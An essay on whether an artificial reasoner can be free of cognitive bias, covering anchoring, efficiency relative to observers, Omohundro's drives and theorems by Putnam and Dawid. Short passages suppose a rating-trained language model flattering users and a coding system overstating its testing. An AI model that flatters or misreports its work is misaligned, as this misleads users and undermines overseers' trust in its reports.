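# Can a reasoner be built without cognitive biases? Known biases, unknown biases and resistance to harmful ideas

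## Cognitive bias, and the question of a reasoner without it

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, one that departs in a predictable direction from a stated norm such as the rules of probability. An example is a gambler's belief that black is due after a long run of red. In everyday speech "bias" also means unfairness, and psychologists have not always distinguished the two senses. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace the word through a century of research and find that some studies use it to mean systematic inaccuracy and others simply error.

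Published lists of cognitive biases are long. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) cites one with 42 entries for social judgment alone and another with 53. Anyone who builds an artificial reasoner can use these lists to test for each bias and try to train it away. The question is whether the resulting reasoner would be free of bias and, if not, what bias would remain.

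### Bias and noise

Suppose two surveyors each measure a 100-metre field four times. The first reports 109, 111, 109 and 111 metres. The second reports 90, 110, 90 and 110. Statisticians usually score inaccuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, and it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter (standard deviation) of the errors around that average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the scatter. Suppose one surveyor's measurements are 10 metres too high on average, with a scatter of 1 metre. Their mean squared error is 100 + 1 = 101. A second surveyor's measurements have an average error of 0 and a scatter of 10 metres, so their mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. The two surveyors are about equally inaccurate, but only the first is biased.

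The difference matters because bias is predictable. Anyone who has seen the first surveyor's earlier figures can take ten metres off the next one and come within a metre of the truth. A landowner who sells by the metre can also exploit the bias by hiring that surveyor every time. Nobody can correct or exploit the second surveyor's errors this way, and they shrink only when someone averages many measurements. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that noise is visible only in the statistics of many judgments, and that he suspected it caused more inaccuracy than bias in many situations. So a reasoner without bias could still often be wrong.

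A reasoner could also be wrong because it lacks information. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "bias" only for obstacles to truth that come from how the mind is built, rather than from the difficulty of getting information or a shortage of computing power. By that definition, a faster machine with more data makes fewer errors from ignorance but may have just as many biases as before.

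### Anchoring and confirmation bias

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky began the best-known research programme on biases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people judge probabilities and quantities by a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, which usually work well but sometimes fail in systematic ways. They compared this to judging distance by sight. People judge a blurred object to be further away, which is usually a sensible rule but leads them to overestimate distances in fog.

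One of their heuristics produces anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a final estimate. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. Subjects who saw a 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and subjects who saw a 65 gave a median of 45. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Nor does an anchor have to come from outside. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product, which one group saw as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8. The median answers were 2,250 and 512. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from there, not far enough. (The correct answer is 40,320.)

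Some philosophers doubt that anchoring is always a mistake. According to The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, someone who does not know when George Washington was born can reasonably start from 1776 and adjust step by step. The answer will probably be close, though on average it will still lean towards the starting point. This is a fair defence of starting points that carry some information, but it is harder to extend to a random number, such as one from spinning a wheel.

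Confirmation bias comes from an older line of work. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as a tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or is supposing. He stresses that it is unwitting, so a lawyer who knowingly builds a one-sided case as part of her job is not an example. Francis Bacon complained of the tendency in 1620. The psychologist Peter Wason published the most famous laboratory test in 1960. He showed people a triplet of numbers, such as 2-4-6, and asked them to find the rule behind it. They could propose further triplets, and he told them whether each one fitted.

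Suppose the rule is "any three increasing numbers" and a participant guesses "successive even numbers". She tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hears yes both times. Each answer makes her more confident, but neither could have shown her the mistake, because every triplet that fits her guess also fits the real rule. If she had tried a triplet that doesn't fit her guess, such as 1-2-3, she would have heard yes again and learned that her guess was wrong. As Hahn and Harris point out, most of Wason's participants did eventually find the rule, and participants could make this mistake without wanting their guess to be true.

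Later researchers extended the term to cases where people do care about the answer. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each read two reports, one concluding that it deters crime and one that it does not. Participants found the report on their own side more convincing and criticized the other more. After reading this mixed evidence, they were more sure of their original view, though the evidence should, if anything, have made them less sure.

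### Error against which norm?

A judgment is called biased relative to a standard, and three standards are in common use. The first is logic and probability theory, which require a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. The second is accuracy, the match between judgments and facts. The third is success at one's goals. Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* groups these, as many writers do, into epistemic rationality, which concerns true beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which concerns getting what one wants.

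A judgment can meet one of these standards and fail another. A gambler might believe that tails becomes more likely with every head in a row and still hold a consistent set of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman use this case to argue that such consistency is not enough, since the gambler's probabilities conflict with the ordinary belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. An inconsistent method can also be about as accurate as the correct one. Someone who puts rain at 80% and a traffic jam at 50%, and averages the two to get 65% for both together, has rated the pair more likely than the jam alone, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. Yet in computer simulations that Hahn and Harris describe, averaging did about as well as the correct calculation when the input probabilities were rough guesses, because multiplication magnifies errors in the inputs and averaging reduces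 them.

In medical screening, accuracy and success, meaning good outcomes for patients, can require different decisions. Suppose that missing a cancer is fifty times as bad as sending a healthy patient for a needless follow-up. The doctor then does best to refer every patient whose chance of cancer exceeds about 2% (one in 51), although nearly all the patients close to that threshold are healthy. A doctor who referred only patients above 50% would classify more of them correctly but miss more cancers. The first doctor errs systematically towards referral if the norm is accuracy, but the second does worse if the norm is success. Much of this conflict disappears if the doctor states the probability and the decision separately, because the probability can then be judged by accuracy and the decision by success. Whether a reasoner counts as free of bias therefore depends on which norm is applied.

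### Language models

The artificial reasoners discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its builders set its internal numbers by training it to predict a vast quantity of existing text. The program writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Builders usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one, typically by rewarding it when the final answer is correct. A chain of thought often improves the answer, but it may omit some of what influenced that answer.

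*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that language models can also exhibit anchoring and confirmation bias. It traces such biases to three sources. The first is the training text, which contains patterns left by the errors of the people who wrote it. The second is the ratings used in training, which came from people with biases of their own. The third is the design of the network, which lets each position in a text draw only on what came before it and so makes the order of information matter, whatever the data. This third source could produce errors peculiar to machines, which may well be missing from psychologists' lists of biases because those lists come from experiments on people.

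### Known and unknown biases

A known bias is one that someone has described well enough to test for. Anchoring is a known bias because anyone can vary the starting number and see whether the estimates change.

Here, an unknown bias means one that neither a system's builders nor the system itself has identified, though an outsider may have. Tversky and Kahneman explain how people can have a bias all their lives without noticing it. For example, a man might be right about only half of the things he calls 90% certain. To find out, he would have to collect all his 90% predictions and count how many came true, and hardly anyone does this. A colleague who kept a record of his predictions could find the bias even if he never did.

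Inductive bias, unlike cognitive bias, is not in itself an error. It is the set of assumptions a learner needs to generalise beyond its data. The triplet 2-4-6 fits "successive even numbers", "increasing by two", "any increasing numbers" and endlessly many other rules. Nothing in the triplet shows which is right, so a learner that didn't favour some rules over others could not guess at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes two ways a predictor can fail. It can ignore its data, for example by always answering 7, or it can match its sample perfectly, including the accidents of that sample, and so do badly on the next one.

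A leaning can even reduce error. Suppose a disease affects 20% of a population and a researcher tests five people. The obvious estimate, the share of the five who are ill, is unbiased in the statistician's sense because it averages 20% over many samples. If the researcher adds one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person to every sample, which amounts to assuming beforehand that all rates are equally likely, the estimates average about 29%. They are now biased, but their mean squared error falls from 0.032 to 0.024 because they vary less from sample to sample. Hahn and Harris show that the same adjustment reduces error for most true rates, though not all. Removing every leaning from a reasoner would therefore be a mistake, even if it were possible.

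Two more terms describe outside sources of failure. An adversary is anyone or anything that searches for inputs on which the reasoner fails, such as a fraudster, a tester hired by the builders, or a program that tries thousands of phrasings an hour. A harmful idea is a claim, argument or goal that damages the judgment or conduct of a reasoner that adopts it. One example is the doctrine that all evidence against a conspiracy was produced by the conspirators, because anyone who accepts it can no longer find out that it is false.

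### Two claims and two readings

There is a simple argument that engineers can build a capable enough reasoner free of every known bias. They can test for a known bias, and a system that can predict its own error can subtract it. Evidence from people makes this look less simple. Tversky and Kahneman observed that psychologists kept trusting their impressions from selection interviews despite knowing the large literature on how poorly such interviews predict outcomes. They also observed that people with extensive statistical training avoided elementary fallacies but made similar errors in less transparent problems. Kahneman told Nesterak that bias in judgment can shrink but never quite vanish. However, he was talking about human judgment, which he distinguished from rules and algorithms, so his remark does not settle the matter for machines.

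The second claim is that once the known biases are gone, the unknown ones are what matter. This does not follow from the first claim, because the remaining errors might be mostly noise or ignorance, and an unknown bias might do almost no harm. Hahn and Harris note that in the 1960s experiments that measured how much people lost by departing from the ideal calculation, the losses tended to be small. But nobody had chosen those problems to hurt the subjects, whereas an adversary looks for the rare question on which a small flaw does a lot of harm.

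Both claims depend on what "free of bias" means. It can mean that the reasoner has no biases at all (the strong reading) or that it has none anybody can name (the weak reading). Passing tests cannot establish the strong reading, because nobody can write a test for a bias that nobody has described, and there are proofs that some errors are unavoidable for any reasoner. Builders can check the weak reading, but the result covers only the biases known at the time. A machine that had passed every test available to psychologists in 1950 would not have faced Wason's triplets or the wheel of fortune. The second claim also makes sense only on the weak reading, because a reasoner with no biases at all has no unknown ones.

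## Deciding what "free of bias" should mean

On the weak reading, whether a reasoner is free of bias depends on the observer. A statistician with a record of a forecaster's past predictions can identify biases that a customer who hears one prediction cannot. A usable standard therefore has to specify the observer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a standard in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend). He calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes an error that the observer could systematically predict.

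### Errors that an observer can predict

Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms every human at every cognitive task, might not know this number exactly, so its estimate will probably be wrong. But if an astronomer had reason to believe beforehand that the estimate would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate. She should therefore not expect the estimate to be wrong in a particular direction.

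Write A for the agent's estimate, X for the true value and K for what the observer knows beforehand. The agent is efficient relative to that observer when

E[A − X | K] = 0

The left-hand side is the expected error given what the observer knows. In practice the condition means that if she uses her knowledge to pick out any group of cases, the errors in that group average zero. This is stricter than requiring the errors to average zero over all cases. Suppose a weather service forecasts temperatures 2 degrees too high on the coast and 2 degrees too low inland, and issues equally many forecasts for each. Its errors average zero, and someone who doesn't know which town a forecast is for cannot improve on it, so the service is efficient relative to that person. It is inefficient relative to someone who can tell from a map whether each town is coastal or inland, because that person can improve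 every forecast.

If the observer also sees the agent's estimates, the condition requires calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. She can pick out the events to which the agent gave 70%, so 70% of them have to happen.

The condition concerns the average error, which can be zero even when errors in one direction are far more likely. Suppose one lottery ticket in 1,000 wins £1,000 and the rest win nothing. If an agent values each ticket at £1, its valuation will predictably be £1 too high for 999 tickets in 1,000 and £999 too low for the winning one. These errors cancel, so nobody could expect to profit by betting against the valuation.

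An agent that is efficient relative to one observer is also efficient relative to anyone who knows only part of what that observer knows, because the first observer can pick out any group of cases that they can. The agent may still be inefficient relative to people who know something the first observer doesn't, such as an adversary who has asked it a million test questions.

This defines the weak reading. Anyone who can test an agent for a bias can learn to predict the bias's direction, so an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity would have no known biases. It would also have no unnamed biases that a person could predict.

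### Share prices and chess programs

Yudkowsky's main comparison is with share prices. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, prices already reflect the information available to traders. He thinks that anyone who claims to predict reliably, a month ahead, that shares in large American companies will move by 10% is mistaken. Prices can be wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but people cannot reliably predict those corrections. If they could predict a rise, they would buy beforehand and push the price up at once. Yudkowsky is also suspicious of apparent exceptions. Someone who makes steady money by selling options (contracts that let the buyer trade at a fixed price later) with a simple strategy is probably like a person selling lottery tickets, making a small gain in most months and occasionally taking a loss that wipes out all the gains.

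Markets remove predictable errors because traders profit by removing them. In an example from Arbital, many investors think for years that a company's chief executive is a mistake, but they can't make money by correcting the company's error, so it continues. The share price often jumps as soon as the company fires him. In this respect, an artificial reasoner is more like the company than the share price. No traders profit by correcting its estimates, so either the reasoner or its builders must correct them.

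Chess illustrates a second kind of efficiency, which concerns actions instead of beliefs. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own goals, as the best strategy the observer can think of:

E[U | the agent's strategy] ≥ E[U | s], for every strategy s that the observer can think of

Here U measures how well the agent's goals are met. A modern chess program has this property relative to an ordinary player. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude it is better than it looks, because she will not find a stronger one by studying the board. Yudkowsky did not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, who might occasionally find a better move. That exception may no longer hold in chess, but people have learned to exploit flaws in superhuman Go programs.

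Both kinds of efficiency require an agent that can consider any hypothesis or strategy that a human can. If the agent sometimes failed to consider a true hypothesis that people do consider, people would make better predictions than the agent in those cases, however badly they did in others.

### Would a superintelligence correct every bias it had?

In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The argument has two premises:

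1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose people could predict some error of a superintelligence. By the second premise, the superintelligence could predict it too. It would then know about the bias, and by the first premise it would already have corrected it. So a superintelligence can't have an error that people could predict.

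The first premise is plausible for simple numerical estimates, where an agent that can predict its error only has to subtract it. Sometimes, however, no correct answer is available. Suppose a traffic service must report a road as either "jammed" or "clear", and every driver believes the report. If it says "clear", the drivers all take the road and jam it, and if it says "jammed", they stay away and the road is clear. The report will be wrong even if the service's operators foresee how drivers will react. Diagonal arguments, which the next section explains, construct such cases on purpose.

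Correcting a bias can also cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent knows that one in 1,000 of its answers contains an overestimate that costs its user £500, and that a check costing £1 per answer would catch it. Checking 1,000 answers would cost £1,000 and save £500, so the agent has a good reason to leave in a bias it knows about.

The premise also assumes that the agent is trying to be accurate. A language model trained on people's ratings may flatter its users because the raters preferred flattering answers. Learning that it flatters them would not by itself give it a reason to stop. People can also keep a bias after discovering it, as the psychologists who went on trusting selection interviews did.

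The second premise is ambiguous. Suppose a system has 100 systematic errors and finds 95 of them itself. Human testers find only 60, but these include 3 of the 5 that the system missed. The system is much better than the testers at predicting its own errors, but they can still predict three that it cannot. The conclusion therefore does not follow if "better" means better overall. It does follow if "better" means at least as good on every error, but accepting the premise then means accepting most of the conclusion. Defining a superintelligence as a system that is better at everything does not help a builder either, because finding out whether a particular system meets the definition would require checking whether people can predict any of its errors.

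People may also have information about a system that the system lacks. A language model usually answers each user without access to its answers to other users, while its builders can compare a million of them. Builders can reduce this gap by giving the system a record of its own answers.

A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. An error should not last if people can predict it and have told the system about it, and if the system aims to be accurate and can easily correct it. This is a reason for optimism about known biases, but it doesn't apply to errors that neither people nor the system can predict.

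### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in another comment that hardly any argument about superintelligence depends on efficiency. A system that is efficient relative to a person is roughly one that is smarter than that person in every way, whereas discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. He saw no qualitative change in the safety problem or in a system's economic value when it goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way. It does become harder for humans to do anything useful at that point, because until then they can still improve on some of the system's judgments.

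Christiano added that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, he was willing to assume a system that is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. Presumably this helps because a designer can then count on the system to understand anything a graduate would, including the purpose of an instruction. A system with superhuman abilities but a few childish misunderstandings is harder to plan for.

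In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but he defended it as a quick way to reject bad predictions. If someone predicts that a superintelligence would pursue its goal by a certain plan, and a person can think of a better plan in five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong. He also wanted a property that separates superintelligences from corporations. Some people class the two together, although corporations often make mistakes that outsiders can see.

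Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* and a comment beneath it hardly disagree about whether an AI system must be efficient to be dangerous. The entry treats efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient but not necessary for many worrying abilities, such as anticipating any tactic a human has thought of. The comment argues that designers should aim for control methods that work across a wide range of abilities, including those of systems better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

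A system can therefore be dangerous long before it meets the standard. Suppose a system writes software better than any engineer but consistently overstates how thoroughly it has tested its code. Anyone who compared its reports with its tests could predict the error, so the system is not efficient relative to that person. It could still do serious damage before anyone made the comparison.

### Does self-improvement remove irrationality?

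The computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected machines to be rational for a different reason. He argued that a system able to improve itself would remove its own irrationality because irrationality is wasteful. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources (space, time, matter or energy) with no benefit from the system's own point of view.

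Circular preferences are one example. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between the three cities, always expecting to like the next one better.

Inconsistent probabilities are another. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance to no rain. It will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains.

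In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) relies on a theorem that develops earlier work by John von Neumann and others. According to this theorem, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as if it had consistent probabilities and a utility function (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome) and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will try to approximate this behaviour unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency.

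In the talk, Omohundro contrasts this process with evolution. A bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his car for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. Evolution corrects irrationality only in situations that occur. A self-improving system, he argues, would consider situations before they arose and would have an incentive to fix any vulnerability it discovered.

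The weak point is that the incentive applies only to "discovered" vulnerabilities, and the system has to discover them with the same faculties that may be flawed. No finite system can examine every possible situation in advance, so it has to choose among them. If it has a blind spot, it may well fail to examine the situations where the blind spot matters.

The theorem also concerns consistency, and a consistent agent can be badly biased. Suppose an agent gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance on days when it rains half the time. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against it, because its probabilities add up to 100%. But a bookmaker who knows the true frequency can sell it tickets that pay £1 if it rains for 90p each, and will make an average of 40p per ticket. The agent could find the vulnerabilities in Omohundro's two examples by examining its own beliefs and preferences, but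 to find this one it would need to compare its beliefs with how often it rains.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh raise further doubts about how strong the incentive would be. They accept that an AI could develop the tendencies Omohundro describes, but think the claim that it very probably would needs extra assumptions. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation for any real system, so an AI could become only partly rational and would get only part of the benefit. Becoming a strict utility maximiser is also risky, because an agent that did not fully understand itself might leave some of its values out of its utility function and lose them permanently.

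Armstrong and colleagues also point out that an agent can be exploitable in theory but lose little in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that lost equally little would have only a weak reason to change. They conclude that the pressure to become rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to find and exploit an agent's weaknesses.

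If so, the pressure to remove a bias depends on the losses the system has suffered from it or can foresee. A bias that does almost no harm in ordinary use could survive many rounds of self-improvement and become harmful only when an adversary found it. A self-improving system would then be more like the bird than Omohundro suggests, although it could probably fix the problem much faster after noticing it.

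### Can a universal mind have a permanent bias?

Followers of Karl Popper make a more philosophical case for optimism. Popper held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, in which people guess, look for mistakes in their guesses and replace them with better ones. The physicist David Deutsch added the claim that people are universal creators of knowledge, meaning that they could in principle produce any explanation that any other mind could. Computers are universal in a similar sense, since even a very simple one can run any program that a complicated one can, given enough time and memory.

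Some of Deutsch's followers infer that a universal mind cannot have a permanent built-in bias. In their view, a mind that reaches a false conclusion because of a bias can criticise that conclusion, work out what went wrong and learn to think differently, so its starting point would make little difference in the long run. They accept that such a mind may be wrong at any given moment. They expect AI systems to be like children who grow up on a desert island and form their own culture, avoiding some of our mistakes and making new ones.

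One reply is that universality concerns what a mind could eventually learn, while a bias concerns what it believes now. On Deutsch's view humans are universal, yet they have had the gambler's fallacy for centuries. Similarly, a universal computer may need a thousand years to run a program that another computer finishes in a second. The claim that a system could eventually correct all its errors is little help to someone deciding whether to use it next month, who needs to know what errors it will make then.

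A bias can also interfere with the criticism that is supposed to remove it. Criticism works only if a mind thinks of the right objection and takes it seriously, and a bias can affect both. A conspiracy theorist may understand every objection to his theory and count each one as further support. Universality implies only that he could escape this error.

It is also unclear whether the argument covers language models. Some people who accept Deutsch's view argue that these models are not universal because they recombine what is in their training text and do not create new explanations. If they are right, the argument gives no reason to expect that a language model could remove its own biases.

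### A uniform error and a rare one

How much people can learn about a bias depends heavily on how it is distributed. Suppose an agent estimates that each of 1,000 building projects will cost £110,000, when each will cost £100,000. Once ten projects are complete, anyone with the records can see that the estimates are 10% too high and correct the rest by dividing them by 1.1. The agent could make the same correction if someone showed it the records.

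Suppose another agent estimates 999 of the projects correctly and puts the remaining one at £110,000. Its average error is £10,000 ÷ 1,000 = £10, or 0.01% of the cost. Someone who checks ten projects at random has only a 1% chance of including the bad one. Knowing the average error hardly helps her either. If she subtracts £10 from every estimate, the 999 correct ones become £10 too low and the bad one is still £9,990 too high. The total absolute error rises from £10,000 to £19,980.

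An observer can correct this error only if they know what distinguishes the bad case. Suppose the agent overestimates only when a plan mixes metres and feet, which normally happens once in 1,000 projects. A contractor whose fee is a percentage of the estimate notices this and starts mixing units in every plan he submits, so the agent now overestimates all of his projects by 10%. The expected error on a project is £10 given what an ordinary user knows, which makes the agent very nearly efficient for her purposes, but £10,000 given what the contractor knows.

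So an agent that is efficient relative to people has no bias that any person can predict. It can still have biases that nobody can predict yet, and its efficiency is not evidence of how many there are or how much they could harm someone in a case that triggers them.

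## What no reasoner can achieve

Several theorems limit what any reasoner can do, however capable. Each concerns a particular task and a particular standard of success, so none of them proves that every mind has a fatal flaw, though people sometimes quote them as if they did.

### Learning without assumptions

No learner can generalise without inductive bias, as the triplet 2-4-6 showed earlier. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued this in 1980, and a small example illustrates it. Suppose a learner must work out which mushrooms are poisonous from three features: whether the cap is red, whether the cap has spots and whether the stem has a ring. That makes eight kinds of mushroom, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. After the learner sees labelled examples of five kinds, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For each unseen kind,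 four of these rules classify it as poisonous and four as safe, so a learner that treats all eight rules alike has no basis for a guess.

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s extend this to comparisons between learners. Suppose one learner assumes that an unseen mushroom is like the most similar one it has seen, and another assumes the opposite. Each gets an average of 1.5 of the three unseen kinds right across the eight remaining rules. Every other learner gets the same average, because exactly half of the rules agree with any guess.

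Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, draws the usual conclusion that assumptions letting a learner succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others. He adds that the precise no-free-lunch theorems depend on how one specifies the learning problem and what counts as success, and that weak enough specifications do allow free lunches.

The averaging is also somewhat suspect, because it gives every rule the same weight and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. Of all the sequences of a million 0s and 1s, fewer than one in 1,000 could come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence, because there are too few short programs. An average over all sequences is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which nobody expects to predict. The theorems prove that any leaning would mislead a reasoner in some possible world, but not that it does so in the actual world.

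### Putnam's theorem

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can learn every pattern that a program could produce. So a builder who makes only the very weak assumption that events follow some such pattern can't guarantee that the reasoner will learn it.

The setting is a sequence of 0s and 1s, such as a record of which days it snowed. A predictor takes the sequence so far and gives a probability that the next item is 1. It succeeds if, as the sequence continues, the probability it gives to each item that actually comes next approaches 100%. A sequence is computable if some program can print it, and a predictor is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. Putnam's theorem is that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. His own proof was rather involved, but Sterkenburg gives a short one:

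1. Take any computable predictor.
2. At each step, run it on the sequence so far, and let the next item be one to which it gives a probability of 50% or less. There is always such an item, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.
3. A program can carry out step 2, so the resulting sequence is computable.
4. The predictor never gives more than 50% to the item that comes next, so its probabilities cannot approach 100%.

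Putnam's proof is a diagonal argument. The name comes from a table that lists functions in rows, with their values for 1, 2, 3 and so on in the columns. Adding 1 to every number on the diagonal gives a new function. It differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on, so it cannot be in the table. Putnam similarly uses a predictor's own output to construct a sequence that the predictor gets wrong.

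Laplace's rule of succession, a simple and respectable predictor, shows what such a sequence can look like. After t items, the rule gives the next item this probability of being a 1:

(number of ones + 1) / (t + 2)

This is the adjustment from the earlier disease example. Applying step 2 to the rule, and choosing 1 whenever there is a tie, gives the following:

| Step | Sequence so far | Probability of 1 | Next item | Loss in bits |
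|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. It is zero for an outcome the predictor was certain of and one bit for an outcome to which it gave 50%. The sequence alternates forever, which is an easy pattern to spot, but after 100 steps Laplace's rule has lost about 103 bits. A predictor that gave 50% every time would have lost 100 bits, and one that assumed alternation from the start would have lost none.

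One can repair the rule by counting separately what follows a 1 and what follows a 0, and applying Laplace's formula to each count. This predictor soon learns the alternating sequence. But step 2 also works on it, producing 1, 1, 0 once, followed by 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated forever. A predictor that looks two items back would learn that sequence but fail on another.

Putnam's theorem rules out a single program that learns every computable sequence. Each computable sequence can still be learned, since someone could write a predictor that assumes that sequence and gets it completely right. The theorem counts against the strong reading of "free of bias", on which a reasoner has no biases at all, because anyone with a copy of a predictor can construct a sequence on which it never favours the correct next term, and can know this in advance.

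In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that seems to escape this limit. It averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving each a starting weight and adjusting it according to how well the hypothesis has predicted so far. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the average's total loss on any sequence exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ w bits. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, even over a million steps. The method therefore learns every computable sequence.

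However, the average is not computable. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a refined version, but Sterkenburg shows that it has a similar problem. A program can approximate the refined version's predictions in the long run, but later approximations need not be closer than earlier ones. To get a forecast, one has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it.

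### Calibration against a hostile world

Calibration is a more modest aim than learning every pattern. If it snows every other day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of snow each day is calibrated, though not very useful. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no forecasting method can guarantee even calibration.

*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) uses an undemanding version of the standard. Days with a forecast chance of snow of 50% or more form one group, and all other days form another. The forecaster passes if the average difference between forecast and outcome shrinks to zero in every group that goes on for ever. An opponent who controls the weather and hears each forecast first can make any forecaster fail. She makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast in the high group is then at least 50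 percentage points too high, and every forecast in the low group is more than 50 points too low. At least one group goes on for ever, and its average difference can't shrink to zero.

This proof covers every forecasting method that gives a definite number each day, computable or not. However, it only works if outcomes react to the forecast or happen to behave as if they did. Real weather does not react, but traffic can, as in the earlier example of drivers who believe a road report. The chance of the outcome must also jump at some point as the forecast changes. Suppose instead that the chance of a jam falls smoothly from 100% when the traffic service forecasts 0% to 0% when it forecasts 100%. Some forecast in between will then be correct, and if the fall is a straight line, that forecast is 50%.

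Mark Schervish extended the result in the same year. He proved that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences, which means too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. He also proved that uncountably many sequences defeat every computable method at once. (No computable sequence can be among them, since some computable predictor gets it exactly right.)

Dawid replied that these sequences are still rare in an important sense. A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for all possible courses of events and updates them by Bayes's theorem as evidence arrives. Dawid had proved that every such forecaster assigns zero total probability to the sequences on which it would be miscalibrated. An event with probability zero can be possible, like a fair coin landing heads for ever, but it is too unlikely to plan for.

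Belot answers with a different sense of "rare", taken from topology, which he explains through a game. Two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. Player 1 wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting endless record, and Player 2 wants to prevent this. Suppose the forecaster has said 70% on each of the first 1,000 days, and it has snowed on 700 of them. Player 2 adds dry days. If the forecasts stay at 70%, she needs 556 dry days to push the average error past 25 points. If the forecasts drop below 50%, she adds snowy days instead, so that those forecasts are too low. Player 1 can reduce the error on his next turn, but Player 2 can raise it again on hers, so it never settles at zero. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible when Player 2 can always keep the record out of it, so by this standard the forecaster typically fails to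 be calibrated.

Neither argument shows how often a forecaster would fail in practice. Dawid's result uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster with absurd starting assumptions gets the same assurance as a sensible one. Belot's standard has the odd consequence that a coin landing heads half the time in the long run is also negligible, because Player 2 can always add enough heads. His argument is more convincing as a warning about self-assessment. A Bayesian reasoner will be certain of its own long-run calibration whatever assumptions it starts from, so its certainty is not evidence that it is calibrated.

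Forecasters can partly escape this problem by using chance. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a 49% and a 51% chance of snow, and the opponent has to fix the weather before the coin lands. The opponent can no longer arrange snow on the 49% days and dry weather on the 51% days. If she makes it snow on both, the forecaster will notice and raise the forecasts. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a suitable method of this kind is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Sham Kakade and Foster later showed that it is enough to calculate an ordinary forecast and round it slightly up or down at random.

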